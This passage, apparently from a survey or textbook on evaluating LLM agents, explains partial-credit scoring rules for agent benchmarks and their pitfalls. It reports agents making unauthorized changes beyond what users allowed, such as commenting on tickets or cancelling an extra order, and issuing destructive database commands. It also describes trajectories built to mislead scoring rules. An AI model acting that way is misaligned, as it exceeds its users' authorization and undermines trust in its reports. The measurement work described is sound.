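Once every subgoal has a verdict, the simplest score is the share that the agent met. If a task has $m$ subgoals, and $v_j$ is 1 when the agent met subgoal $j$ and 0 otherwise, the agent's progress is:

$$p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j$$

Mei Davis's task could have four subgoals: the agent tells her both savings amounts correctly, she agrees to the return, the agent returns the bottle, and the refund goes to her credit card. The agent that immediately transferred her to a human met none, so its progress is 0. The agent that chose a gift card for the refund met three, so its progress is 0.75. Task success is 0 for both.

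Adding a fifth subgoal, that the agent doesn't exchange the bed or the chair, would raise these scores to 0.2 and 0.8, although neither agent has done any more work. Many scoring choices similarly change the score without any change in the agent's behaviour.

### AgentBoard's progress rate

In AgentBoard, Ma and colleagues calculate progress after every step. For a task with $K$ subgoals, the progress rate at step $t$ is:

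$$r_t = \max_{0 \le i \le t} \; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k)$$

Here $f(s_i, g_k)$ is 1 if the state after step $i$ matches subgoal $k$, and the maximum keeps the highest score reached so far.

Taken literally, the formula counts only subgoals that match the same state. But AgentBoard often detects subgoals from the environment's latest message, which usually matches only one pattern. The chore with the egg and the microwave has four subgoals, so under this reading its score could never exceed 0.25. The program presumably keeps a record of earlier matches, because the published scores accumulate over a run. In one text adventure, a single step raises progress from 0.43 to 0.57, which fits an agent going from three to four of seven subgoals.

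When a task has no list of subgoals, the program compares the whole state with the goal. Suppose the goal is to have block A on block B and block B on the table. If both blocks are on the table, one of the two conditions holds, so the score is 0.5.

### Area under the progress curve

Two agents can end with the same progress and get there at different speeds. In TED, Chong and colleagues measure progress after every turn to capture this. Suppose two agents attempt a task with five subgoals and a limit of eight turns:

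| Progress after turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Both finish in three turns, but A did more of the work early. The area under the progress curve (AUC) is higher for A. (This is not the AUC that researchers used to test judges and checklists.) Chong and colleagues define it as

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^T p(t)\,dt$$

where $T$ is the maximum number of turns, $p(0)$ is 0, and straight lines connect the turns. This gives 6.9 for A and 6.1 for B, yet none of the published values exceeds 1, so the authors must have rescaled the area somehow.

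The code shows how. SAP, the software company where most of the authors work, has published it, and SAP's *Source code for agent_inspect.metrics.scorer.progress* carries the last score of a short conversation forward to the turn limit. SAP's *Source code for agent_inspect.metrics.scorer.auc* then starts the curve at turn 1 instead of turn 0 and squeezes the turns into an interval of length 1. With a limit of $L$ turns, this amounts to:

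$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{t=1}^{L-1}\frac{p(t)+p(t+1)}{2}$$

For A, the sum is $0.7 + 0.9 + 5 = 6.6$, and dividing by 7 gives 0.943. For B, it is $0.3 + 0.7 + 5 = 6$, which gives 0.857.

The published figures fit this version. On one airline task with a limit of 15 turns, GPT-4o mini met its last subgoal in the second turn and had an AUC of 0.982. If it met half of the subgoals in the first turn, the formula gives $(0.75 + 13)/14 = 0.982$. Mistral Nemo finished the same task in the first turn and scored exactly 1. If the curve started from 0 at turn 0 and the area were divided by 15, the highest possible score would be 0.967.

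The result depends on the turn limit. SAP's *agent_inspect.metrics.scorer package*, the documentation for the code, gives a default of 20 turns. With that limit, the same two conversations would score 0.979 and 0.947, shrinking the gap between the agents from 0.086 to 0.032. Chong and colleagues used 15 turns for τ²-bench and 8 for ToolSandbox, so AUC values from the two benchmarks aren't comparable.

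AUC also mixes speed with completion. An agent that meets four of five subgoals in the first turn and then gets stuck scores 0.8. An agent that asks questions for three turns and meets all five subgoals in the fourth scores 0.64, even though only this agent did what the user wanted. This is a serious drawback for customer service, where a careful agent often has to ask questions before it can act.

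Chong and colleagues give an example of the problem in which a user with only a vague idea of how the assistant works asks for today's reminder. GPT-5 asks about the time zone and whether the user wants every reminder or just the next one. Mistral Nemo calls its tools immediately and twice reports finding nothing before the user suggests looking at any future date. Both agents find the reminder in the fifth turn, but Mistral Nemo has an AUC of 0.88 and GPT-5 only 0.61.

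The subgoals explain much of this gap. The four are getting the current time, searching the reminders, searching the reminders after getting the time, and telling the user what the reminder says. Mistral Nemo's score fits an agent that met the first three in its first turn. It would then have had 75% of the credit by the time it told the user that there was no reminder.

### Progress per turn

For tasks where early progress doesn't matter, Chong and colleagues propose progress per turn (PPT). If the agent first reaches its final progress in turn $T$, then:

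$$\text{PPT} = \frac{p(T)}{T}$$

Agents A and B both get 1/3, since each finished in the third turn. The path they took makes no difference.

PPT is misleading when agents end with different amounts of progress. SAP's *Source code for agent_inspect.metrics.scorer.ppt* divides the highest progress by the number of the first turn that reached it, so an agent that meets half of the subgoals in the first turn and none afterwards gets 0.5. That is higher than the scores of A and B, which both completed the task. Agent A would have scored 0.4 if it had stopped after the second turn, so meeting the last subgoal lowered its score.

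This seems to have happened in the airline task above. When the simulated user gave vague instructions, Mistral Nemo had a PPT of 0.25 and an AUC of 0.482, while GPT-4o mini had a PPT of 0.125 and an AUC of 0.714. These values are consistent with a run in which Mistral Nemo stayed at half of the subgoals from the second turn on, and one in which GPT-4o mini reached full progress in the eighth. If so, the agent that failed had twice the PPT of the agent that succeeded. PPT is therefore best used to compare attempts with the same final progress.

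### How the wording of subgoals sets their weights

A plain share gives every subgoal the same weight, so whoever writes the list also decides how much each part of the task counts. The effect can be large, as in the ToolSandbox scenario about finding the user's current city, where TED's grading notes cover two of the settings twice:

1. Low battery mode is off.
2. The agent enables WiFi.
3. The agent enables WiFi after turning off low battery mode.
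4. The agent enables location services.
5. The agent enables location services after turning off low battery mode.
6. The agent calls the tool that returns the current location.
7. The agent tells the user that they are in Cupertino.

Suppose an agent changes the three settings in the right order and then stops without looking up the city. It still meets five of the seven notes, so its progress is 0.71. Without the repeats (notes 3 and 5), it would meet three of five, or 0.6. If one note covered all three settings, it would meet one of three, or 0.33.

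None of these numbers is the true one. The user wanted to know the city and got nothing, which favors the lowest. But someone trying to fix the agent may want a separate verdict for each setting, to see which one caused trouble. One solution is to keep the separate verdicts for diagnosis and group them before calculating the score.

The way a program groups the verdicts also matters. In Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, agents research a topic on the web and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each of the 110 tasks has several checkpoints, and each checkpoint consists of several smaller checks. One task is a presentation on the history of video games, with four checkpoints of 6, 8, 4 and 4 checks. Suppose an agent passes 6, 4, 4 and 3 of them. Gill and colleagues calculate four scores from such results, and the last column gives the scores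 of their best agent, Perplexity's Comet browser, over all tasks:

| Score | Calculation | Example | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 1 only if all 22 checks pass | 0 | 2.7% |
| Share of checkpoints passed in full | 2/4 | 0.50 | 35.4% |
| Average share of checks within each checkpoint | (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.75)/4 | 0.81 | 70.0% |
| Share of all checks | 17/22 | 0.77 | 64.7% |

Depending on the scoring rule, the same verdicts make Comet look nearly useless or fairly good. The rule can also change which agent ranks higher. GPT-5.5, working only from the text of each web page, passed more checkpoints in full than Claude Opus 4.7 with screenshots (20.6% against 16.7%), but a slightly smaller share of all checks (38.0% against 39.1%).

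Averaging within checkpoints first makes a check count for more when its checkpoint has fewer checks. In the video-game task, each check in a checkpoint of four adds 1/16 to the score, and each check in the checkpoint of eight adds 1/32. This weighting makes sense if the checkpoints are equally important and some take more checks to describe.

### Explicit weights

Benchmark developers can also choose the weights openly. If subgoal $j$ has weight $w_j$, the score becomes:

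$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A repeated note has the same effect as doubling a weight, but an explicit weight is easier for readers to notice and question.

The weights can reflect how much harm a failure would do. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), which tests personal assistants, gives the largest weights to safety checks so that success on many routine tasks doesn't hide a leak of personal information in the score. Someone still has to decide how many routine tasks equal one leak, because the data can't determine that number.

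Another approach is to base the weights on difficulty. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computing infrastructure, uses

$$w_c = (1 - p_c) + 0.1$$

where $p_c$ is the share of recorded attempts that passed check $c$. A check that 95% of attempts passed has a weight of 0.15, and one that no attempt passed has a weight of 1.1, over seven times as much. The developers calculated the weights once and then froze them, so testing a new agent doesn't change the published scores.

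These weights separate agents well, but a harder subgoal isn't always more important. Most agents may refund the right card, yet that may still be the part the customer cares about most. The formula also gives the highest weight to any check that is impossible to pass because the answer key is wrong, since its pass rate is 0.

Badly chosen weights can hide progress. In the original scoring of AgentBoard's science experiments, an agent that had to freeze orange juice could get all 100 points from a few main subgoals. Other necessary conditions, such as being in the same place as the juice, were worth only about one point each. An agent could therefore do a lot of useful work before the first main subgoal and still score close to zero. Ma and colleagues replaced these with subgoals that all have the same weight.

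Some benchmarks combine weights with mandatory requirements. In Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, agents carry out 50 tasks at two simulated banks, and failing a mandatory requirement sets the whole score to 0. In the multi-turn tasks, an attempt that passes every mandatory requirement gets the average of two numbers: the share of automatic checks it passed and the weighted share of its rubric criteria. With $M$ as the set of mandatory requirements, the score is:

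$$S = \frac{S_{\text{checks}} + S_{\text{rubric}}}{2} \times \prod_{j \in M} v_j$$

In practice, this is close to all-or-nothing scoring. Of 1,600 attempts by four models, only 130 (about 8%) received a score between 0 and 1. It is hard to tell from such a score why an agent failed, so Rupawalla also keeps the verdict on each criterion.

Weights don't solve the problem of subgoals that a good agent can skip. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) describes a simple remedy for some tasks: if the final deliverable is correct, the agent also gets credit for the earlier checkpoints. In symbols, the verdict on each earlier checkpoint becomes

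$$v_j' = \max(v_j, v_{\text{final}})$$

In ToolSandbox's text-message scenario, an agent that found the phone number without searching the contacts would then score 1 instead of 0.75. The rule suits subgoals that are only a means to the final result, but not required checks, such as verifying that a charge is a duplicate before refunding it. An agent that guessed correctly would get credit for a check it never made.

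### Why high progress can go with low success

An agent can meet most of its subgoals and still fail most of its tasks. Suppose it meets each subgoal 90% of the time, and the results are independent of one another. Its expected progress is 0.9, however many subgoals there are. Its chance of success is the chance of meeting all $m$ of them:

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.9^m$$

This is 0.59 for five subgoals and 0.35 for ten. The calculation applies when a task has more requirements, each equally hard. Splitting the same task more finely doesn't change how well an agent does, and the agent will usually meet each half of a split subgoal more often than it met the whole.

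Subgoals are rarely independent, however. An agent that finds the wrong order will probably get the item, the refund and the explanation wrong too. Dependence leaves expected progress at 0.9, because the average of the subgoals' chances is the same either way, but it can change the chance of success a great deal:

| How the failures fall | Expected progress | Success with five subgoals | Success with ten subgoals |
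|---|---|---|---|
| All subgoals fail in the same trials | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Each subgoal fails independently | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| No two subgoals fail in the same trial | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the last row, each subgoal fails in a different 10% of trials. With ten subgoals, every trial has exactly one failure, so the agent never succeeds even though its average progress is 0.9. We can infer very little about the success rate from average progress unless we also know how the failures are distributed across trials.

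Expected progress is lower when subgoals form a chain. Suppose each of five subgoals is possible only after the previous one, and the agent completes each one it reaches 90% of the time. Success is still 0.59, but expected progress falls to 0.74 because the agent reaches the later subgoals less often. An early mistake in a chain lowers progress more than a late one, so an agent with a single weakness at the start can appear weak on every subgoal.

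Results from *ClawMark* (2026) suggest that real failures do cluster. Its agents do office work over several simulated days, and each of the 100 tasks has between 6 and 29 weighted checks, averaging 15.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a score of 75.8% and fully completed 14% of the tasks. If it had passed each check independently with a 75.8% chance, it would have completed only about 1.4% of tasks with 15.4 checks. Short tasks are easier to complete, but that can't explain the whole difference, because even if every task had either 6 or 29 checks, with the same average, independent checks would give a completion rate of only 11%.

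One likely reason is that some tasks are easier than others, so an agent passes nearly every check on one task and far fewer on another. Dependence between checks within a task probably adds to this. The scores alone can't separate the two explanations, and the comparison is only approximate because the checks have different weights. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower than Sonnet, at 74.6%, but completed 20% of the tasks. Each model ran only once, so the reversal may be partly luck.

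Independence also matters for measuring the judge's uncertainty. If $z_j$ is the share of judge runs that passed subgoal $j$, Chong and colleagues calculate the variance of the progress score as:

$$\text{Var}(p) = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j(1 - z_j)$$

This formula is correct only if the verdicts on different subgoals vary independently. That is a reasonable assumption in TED, where each note gets its own call to the judge, but it would be a poor one if a single call covered all the notes. Suppose the judge passes each of five notes in three out of five runs. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22. But if the judge misread the whole conversation in two runs and failed every note, progress would be 0 in those runs and 1 in the other three, and the standard deviation would be 0.49.

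### Averaging over tasks of different lengths

Suppose an agent meets both subgoals of a short task and four of the ten subgoals of a long one. Averaging the two progress scores gives $(1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7$, while pooling the subgoals gives $6/12 = 0.5$.

Most benchmarks average over tasks, which keeps a task from counting more just because it has more points. In *SaaSBench* (2026), where agents build business software, the maximum number of points per task ranges from 174 to 1,489, so pooling points across tasks would make the largest task count more than eight times as much as the smallest. The number of points also depends partly on how finely someone divided the task, which has little to do with the task's importance. Pooling is more useful for questions such as how often agents get payment methods wrong across all tasks.

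An average over tasks should come with an error range that treats the task as the unit, because subgoals from the same conversation are not independent evidence, and neither are repeated attempts at the same task. Rupawalla therefore drew random samples of whole tasks, keeping each task's eight attempts together. For GPT-6.1 Sol's 200 attempts at the 25 multi-turn tasks, the average score was 0.439, with a 95% interval from 0.265 to 0.614. That interval is wide for 200 attempts, which suggests that adding tasks would often help more than adding trials.

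### Thresholds

A threshold turns progress back into a pass or a fail. Chong and colleagues' version of pass@k allows for one, counting a trial as a success if its progress reaches a chosen value. With a threshold of 1, the agent has to meet every subgoal, which is how success is defined in SAP's code.

With a lower threshold, the number of subgoals an agent can miss depends on how many the task has. At 0.8, it can miss one of five or two of ten, but if there are only four, it must meet them all. Which subgoal the agent missed also matters, but the threshold doesn't account for it. If Mei's task had five subgoals, including the ban on exchanges, the agent that refunded a gift card would pass at 0.8.

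Thresholds make more sense when the underlying score is noisy. A text comparison may give 0.96 to a perfectly good message, and the agent shouldn't fail for the missing 0.04. It's usually better to apply the threshold to that one comparison and then require every subgoal to pass.

### Average and best scores over repeated trials

If an agent attempts a task $k$ times and its progress in trial $l$ is $p_l$, TED's two summaries are:

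$$\text{mean progress} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k} p_l, \qquad \text{best progress} = \max_{1 \le l \le k} p_l$$

Both are then averaged over the tasks. Best progress is a partial-credit version of pass@k, and it suits customer service just as poorly.

Suppose one agent has progress scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1 in four trials, and another scores 0.8 every time. The means are 0.4 and 0.8, but the best scores are 1 and 0.8, so the less reliable agent ranks higher when only the best trial counts. Taking the maximum discards every bad trial, and an agent whose results vary widely is more likely to have one very good trial than a steady agent with the same average.

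This affects published comparisons. On TED's airline tasks with an expert user, Mistral Large and GPT-4.1 both had a best progress of 0.94 over 20 trials, but their mean progress was 0.54 and 0.75, respectively. The effect also appears with full task success in Rupawalla's multi-turn banking tasks. Grok 4.7 completed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 14 for GPT-6.1 Sol. But Sol completed five tasks in all eight attempts, while Grok completed none that reliably. Sol also had the higher success rate for a single attempt (42.5% against 36.5%).

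Judge errors make the best score even less trustworthy. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of incomplete trials as complete, and these errors are independent, an agent that fails all 20 trials has a 64% chance of at least one false success. The same errors would raise its average success rate by only five percentage points. The best score also tends to rise with the number of trials, so a best of 20 on τ²-bench isn't comparable with a best of 8 on ToolSandbox.

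Chong and colleagues also report the best AUC and the best PPT for each task, but the best progress, AUC and PPT can come from different trials. Suppose an agent meets half of the subgoals in the first turn of one trial and then gets stuck, and in another trial it completes the task in eight turns. Its best progress is 1 and its best PPT is 0.5, the same as for an agent that finished the task in two turns, though it never did so in any trial. Choosing one trial first and taking all three measures from it, or averaging each measure over all the trials, would avoid the problem.

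## Credit for work that was undone, harmful or done by someone else

Several of these scores assume that once an agent has met a subgoal, the subgoal stays met. AgentBoard's progress rate, from Ma and colleagues, keeps the highest value reached so far. The main text of *VitaBench* describes a criterion as permanently marked once an agent satisfies it. Chong and colleagues state the assumption explicitly for TED's progress curve, which therefore never falls.

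The assumption does little harm in AgentBoard's household chores. An agent that opens the fridge, takes out the egg and closes the door should still get credit for opening it. But in many databases, an agent can perform a rollback, an action that undoes a subgoal it met earlier.

### A flight that the agent books and then cancels

Suppose a customer wants a flight, a hotel room and a rental car, and each booking is a subgoal. The agent books the flight in the first turn and the room in the second. The customer then asks for a window seat, so the agent cancels the flight to rebook it, but someone else buys the last ticket first. The agent books the car in the fourth turn.

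| After turn | Bookings that exist | Current state | Highest value so far | Permanent marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Flight, room | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Room | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Room, car | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

If the conversation had ended after the third turn, both rules that look back would have given the agent twice the credit it deserved. After the fourth turn, permanent marks give a perfect score, although the three bookings never existed at the same time and the customer can't fly. This affects task success as well as partial credit, because VitaBench counts a trial as a success if every criterion has a mark. This trial would pass unless the judge removed the mark for the flight, which the judge's prompt allows it to do.

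ToolSandbox, by Lu and colleagues, can also give credit for work that the agent later undid. It lets a milestone match any snapshot that fits the required order, so a condition that held in the fourth snapshot can earn full credit even if the agent reversed it in the eighth. Its check for changes between two milestones can catch some reversals, but not one that comes after the last milestone.

With grading notes, whether an agent gets credit for work it later undid can depend on the wording. An agent that turned the WiFi on and later turned it off satisfies "Agent should enable WiFi" but not "WiFi is on when the conversation ends".

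### Scoring the final state and the agent's own changes

The simplest alternative is to check every condition once, at the end. If $s_T$ is the final state and $g_j(s_T)$ is 1 when condition $j$ holds in it, then:

$$P_{\text{state}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j(s_T)$$

This score doesn't depend on who did the work. If the customer gave up on the agent and booked the car on the company's website, the agent would get credit for the car. Yang and colleagues therefore define a second score in PartHackBench:

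$$P_{\text{agent}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j(s_T)\, a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 if the agent made the latest change that affected condition $j$, and 0 otherwise. A program finds that change by reading the event log backwards. When the customer books the car, $P_{\text{state}}$ is still 0.67, but $P_{\text{agent}}$ is 0.33. The agent also gets no credit for conditions that were true from the start.

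Yang and colleagues present this as a bookkeeping rule rather than a general account of causation. It would work badly for τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the customer operates the phone, because the log would list the customer as the cause and a good agent would get no credit. A fairer rule would also credit the agent for changes the customer made on its instructions, but someone would have to check the messages to apply it.

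An agent can also get credit for changes made by the reference solution. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function resets the database, runs the reference solution in it and never restores the agent's version. The benchmark's own software isn't affected, because it uses the score the function returns and doesn't read the database again. But the researchers' software scored each trial in a separate pass after the session ended, when the database already contained the reference solution's results. In a test, an agent that said goodbye without changing anything passed the database check. Saving the agent's final state before running anything else would prevent this.

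### When earlier events still count

Scoring the final state can't fully replace scoring the interaction history, because many subgoals don't change the database. VitaBench makes this point about recommendations. An agent that suggests a suitable restaurant has done something useful even if the user never books a table.

Some changes are also supposed to be temporary. In ToolSandbox, an agent has to turn off low battery mode before it can turn on the WiFi, and it might reasonably turn low battery mode back on afterward. If "low battery mode is off" were a subgoal and the evaluator checked only the final state, the agent would lose credit because it restored the user's setting.

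The right moment to check depends on the kind of subgoal:

| Kind of subgoal | When it has to hold |
|---|---|
| Condition on the database | At the end of the conversation, unless it is only a means to something else |
| Look-up or other required tool call | At any point before the agent relies on the result |
| Order between events | At the moment of the later event |
| Information given to the user | At any point, provided the agent doesn't contradict it later |
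| Prohibition | Throughout the conversation |

A later message can also undo an earlier one. If Mei Davis agrees to the return but changes her mind before the agent processes it, her earlier "yes" no longer counts. If the agent tells her the correct refund amount and later gives a wrong one, it has left her misinformed.

Benchmark developers can build this into the score by labelling each subgoal as lasting or momentary when they write it. The verdict is then:

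$$v_j = \begin{cases} g_j(s_T) & \text{if subgoal } j \text{ has to last} \\ \max_{t \le T} g_j(s_t) & \text{if it only has to happen once} \end{cases}$$

### How scoring rules performed in PartHackBench

Yang and colleagues tested several scoring rules on 18 small, artificial tasks that they had held out while developing the method. For 15 of the tasks, they obtained a pair of trajectories, one an ordinary partial attempt and the other a misleading one. Both trajectories in a pair end with the same conditions met, and the agent is responsible for the same ones in both. They therefore deserve the same score, and any extra credit for the misleading trajectory is an error.

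In a second test, Yang and colleagues took the ordinary attempt at each of 14 tasks and added a rollback, a step that undid at least one condition and so should lower a sound score. The last column of the table shows how far each rule's score was from the true progress on the 18 ordinary attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Scoring rule | Average extra credit | Rollbacks that lowered the score | Average error on ordinary attempts |
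|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value so far | 0.252 | 0 of 14 | 0 |
| Final state | 0 | 14 of 14 | 0 |
| DeepSeek judge | 0.022 | 10 of 14 | 0.036 |
| Gemini judge with its own checklist | 0.017 | 12 of 14 | 0.041 |
| Task success only | 0 | – | 0.540 |

The average extra credit of 0.252 equals about one extra subgoal out of four. The 95% interval runs from 0.154 to 0.351, and individual tasks ranged from no extra credit to 0.6.

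The results for the first two rules follow largely from their definitions. A score that keeps its highest value can't fall after a rollback. The final-state rule checks the same conditions that define true progress in this test, so it could hardly score progress incorrectly. In a real benchmark, those conditions might be incomplete or badly written, which would make the final-state score wrong.

The judges' results are more informative because they weren't guaranteed in advance. Both judges were much harder to mislead than the highest-value rule, but one missed four of the rollbacks and the other missed two. When Yang and colleagues selected misleading trajectories for each judge separately, the extra credit rose to 0.069 for the DeepSeek judge and 0.048 for the Gemini judge. Because the trajectories were deliberately misleading, these figures don't measure how often ordinary agents get undeserved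 credit.

The highest-value rule made no errors on the ordinary attempts, which contained no temporary gains. A developer who validated it only on such attempts would have no reason to suspect a problem, so it's worth adding a few attempts with rollbacks to any validation set.

Scoring only task success never gave too much credit, but it understated partial progress by 0.54 on average. None of the ordinary attempts was complete, so they all scored 0, and the error equals their average progress. The error would have been smaller if more of the attempts had been complete or had made little or no progress.

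Accounting for who made each change did not affect extra credit or the number of rollbacks detected. Only four of the tasks were designed to test this, so the result is weak evidence that attribution doesn't matter.

### Telling a judge about undone work

In *MYPCBENCH*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) prompt the judge to fail a criterion if a later step undid it, for instance by overwriting correct data with wrong data. The benchmark has 184 tasks on a simulated Linux desktop with 17 web applications, all filled with the records of one fictional user. Each task has 3 to 13 weighted criteria, which the judge checks one at a time using the agent's full action history and the screenshots.

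This fix is easy to make, and it matters more when partial credit makes up much of the score. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 81.8 out of 100 on the weighted criteria but fully completed only 55.4% of the tasks. The judge still has to determine on its own which criteria a later step can undo. In one task, the user asks the agent to check that Pam is among the contacts in a chat application before sending her $100. Cancelling the payment would undo the transfer, but closing the chat wouldn't undo the check.

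The same prompt tells the judge to consider only the criterion it is given and ignore all other implicit requirements. An agent that paid Pam correctly and then also sent money to someone else could therefore pass every criterion, unless one of them ruled out the second payment.

### Harm that a list of subgoals misses

A list of required subgoals covers only what the agent should do. If an agent handles Mei's return correctly but also cancels another of her orders, its progress is 1, whereas τ-bench's database comparison would give it 0. Replacing that comparison with a list of subgoals therefore removes a protection against unwanted actions. PartHackBench doesn't test for this either, since its matched pairs can differ in anything outside the listed conditions.

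*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often such things happen in ordinary office work. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes that the user has authorized. A program extracts every successful change from the trajectory and removes the authorized ones:

$$\text{unauthorized changes} = W \setminus A$$

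Here $W$ is the set of changes the agent made, and $A$ is the set it was allowed to make, including some routine bookkeeping. In one type of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket.

Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal also included an unauthorized change. That figure is somewhat inflated because it includes 45 ambiguous tasks, in which the agent should ask a question before changing anything. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as having met the goal. On the other 156 tasks, the share was 4.1% (95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%).

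An unauthorized change isn't necessarily harmful. Some employers would welcome the comment on the ticket. Three people who hadn't worked on the benchmark reviewed a sample of changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those. They reached no clear majority on the rest, so the boundary depends partly on policy.

### Zeroing the score, penalties and separate reports

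ToolSandbox accounts for harm with minefields, which are forbidden events that reduce the score to 0. Researchers still use this rule, for example in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), which counts a scenario as a success if the score is above 0.55. An agent can therefore succeed after missing four of ten milestones, but fails if it makes a single forbidden call. Minefields only detect harmful events that somebody thought of in advance, and few people would write one against cancelling Mei's other order.

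Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, avoid this by forbidding everything that the task doesn't call for. Their 224 tasks use copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. A program compares the databases before and after each attempt and lists every record that the agent added, deleted or changed. Each difference must match one of the task's assertions or involve a field that the developers chose to ignore, such as a timestamp. The score for a task is:

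$$s = \text{clean} \times \sum_{a} \text{sat}(a)$$

The sum counts the assertions that hold, and "clean" is 0 if there is any unexplained difference. In one task, the agent has to delete a misfiled copy of a document and tag the correctly filed one. If it does both but also deletes an unrelated file, it scores 0. This catches harm that nobody foresaw, but it requires a complete list of acceptable changes. If the list omitted harmless notes, an agent that added one would also score 0.

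Comparing the first and last states also misses harm that the agent reversed. If an agent posts a confidential message in the wrong Slack channel and then deletes it, the database may look unchanged, even though colleagues may have read the message. Such harm may still matter after it is undone, although good work that the agent undid deserves no credit. SABench's check would catch the message because it examines every change in the trajectory.

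Damage is less serious if it can be repaired, so *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) separates initial damage from permanent loss. After each trial, the researchers ran the database's recovery procedure and checked whether planted records were still missing or altered. They also recorded destructive commands that the database refused, since an agent that tried to delete everything is dangerous even if it failed. Before the experiment, they damaged each database on purpose to confirm that their program would detect the damage.

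Such distinctions could guide a penalty, which is gentler than a zero. If $p$ is the agent's progress, $h_k$ is the number of harmful changes of type $k$ and $\lambda_k$ is the penalty for each, then:

$$S = p - \sum_k \lambda_k h_k$$

With a penalty of 0.25 for wrongly cancelling an order, the agent that completed Mei's return would score 0.75. The agent that refunded a gift card got the same score, although it made a mistake in the task itself rather than doing something harmful. An agent that met half of the subgoals and harmed nothing would score lower than either. A larger penalty would change the ranking, but its size is as much a matter of judgment as any other weight.

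Zeroing avoids this trade-off but brings back some of the problems of all-or-nothing scoring. The agent that completed Mei's return and cancelled an extra order would get the same 0 as the one that transferred her to a human without doing anything. But attempts without side effects keep their partial credit. In Agent-Diff, DeepSeek-v3.2 passed 76% of tasks but scored 88.1 out of 100 overall, so its incomplete attempts presumably earned substantial partial credit.

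For diagnosis, it's better to report progress and harm separately. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes how ThinkingBox's evaluator reports differences field by field and also checks for extra effects such as duplicate records. A reader can therefore distinguish a wrong value in the right record from a change to a record that the agent should have left alone.

Reporting separate figures can also change which agent looks best. In SABench, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the user's goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1% of runs), but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in only 7.5%. In a test on 115 of the tasks, telling three models to ask for confirmation reduced the rate of unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% but lowered the share of goals met by 13 to 17 percentage points. A score based only on required subgoals would have shown the drop in goals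 met but not the reduction in unauthorized changes.

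## Labelling errors at the level of subgoals

An error label is a short name for what went wrong, attached to a failed subgoal or to a single step. In Mei Davis's task, the failed subgoal might be "the refund goes to her credit card", and a suitable label would be "wrong payment method in the return tool". Unlike the subgoal, which is specific to one task, the label can apply to many tasks, so a developer can count how often an agent makes the same kind of mistake across a benchmark.

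### How TED names an error

TED's judge writes a short argument before each verdict, and Chong and colleagues turn these arguments into labels. GPT-4.1, which is also the judge, does the naming:

1. A program collects every subgoal that at least one run of the judge marked incomplete.
2. If all the runs failed the subgoal, GPT-4.1 reads the first run's explanation and reduces it to a short category name. The name must include the tool if the mistake involved one.
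3. If the runs disagreed, GPT-4.1 names an error from each run's explanation separately. Another prompt then groups the names that mean the same thing and picks the most common. In a tie, it prefers the more specific name.
4. GPT-4.1 clusters the names from all the failed subgoals. It bases each cluster's title on the subgoals where possible, and keeps errors that involve different tools apart.

If $z_j$ is the share of judge runs that passed subgoal $g_j$, and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the set of explanations from those runs, the list from the first step is:

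$$\mathcal{E} = \{(g_j, \mathbf{e}_j) : z_j < 1\}$$

This list includes more subgoals than are counted as failed in the score. A subgoal that passes in two of three runs counts as met by majority vote but still gets an error label. In the third step, GPT-4.1 then has to name an error from three explanations, two of which support a pass and can outweigh the third. Using only the explanations that ended in a failure would avoid this.

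The naming prompt contains the subgoal and the judge's explanation but not the trajectory. If the judge misread the conversation, the label will describe a mistake the agent never made, and no later step can correct it.

### Separating the judge's variation from the agent's

When a subgoal passes in some results and fails in others, either the agent or the judge may be inconsistent. An evaluator can measure the two separately by rerunning the judge on the same trajectory and rerunning the agent to produce new ones.

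Chong and colleagues plot each trial as a dot at its average progress over all the judge's runs, with an error bar for the variance between those runs. Long bars mean that the judge is unsure, and widely spread dots mean that the agent's results vary. The standard formula for splitting a variance expresses the same idea. If trial $l$ has average progress $\bar{p}_l$ and judge variance $\sigma_l^2$, and the average over all $k$ trials is $\bar{p}$, then:

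$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}\sigma_l^2}_{\text{between judge runs}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}(\bar{p}_l - \bar{p})^2}_{\text{between trials}}$$

Suppose an agent attempts a task with five subgoals four times, and the judge reads each trial five times:

| Trial | Judge's verdicts | Average progress | Judge variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three subgoals always pass | 0.60 | 0 |
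| 2 | Three subgoals always pass | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 | Two subgoals always pass | 0.40 | 0 |
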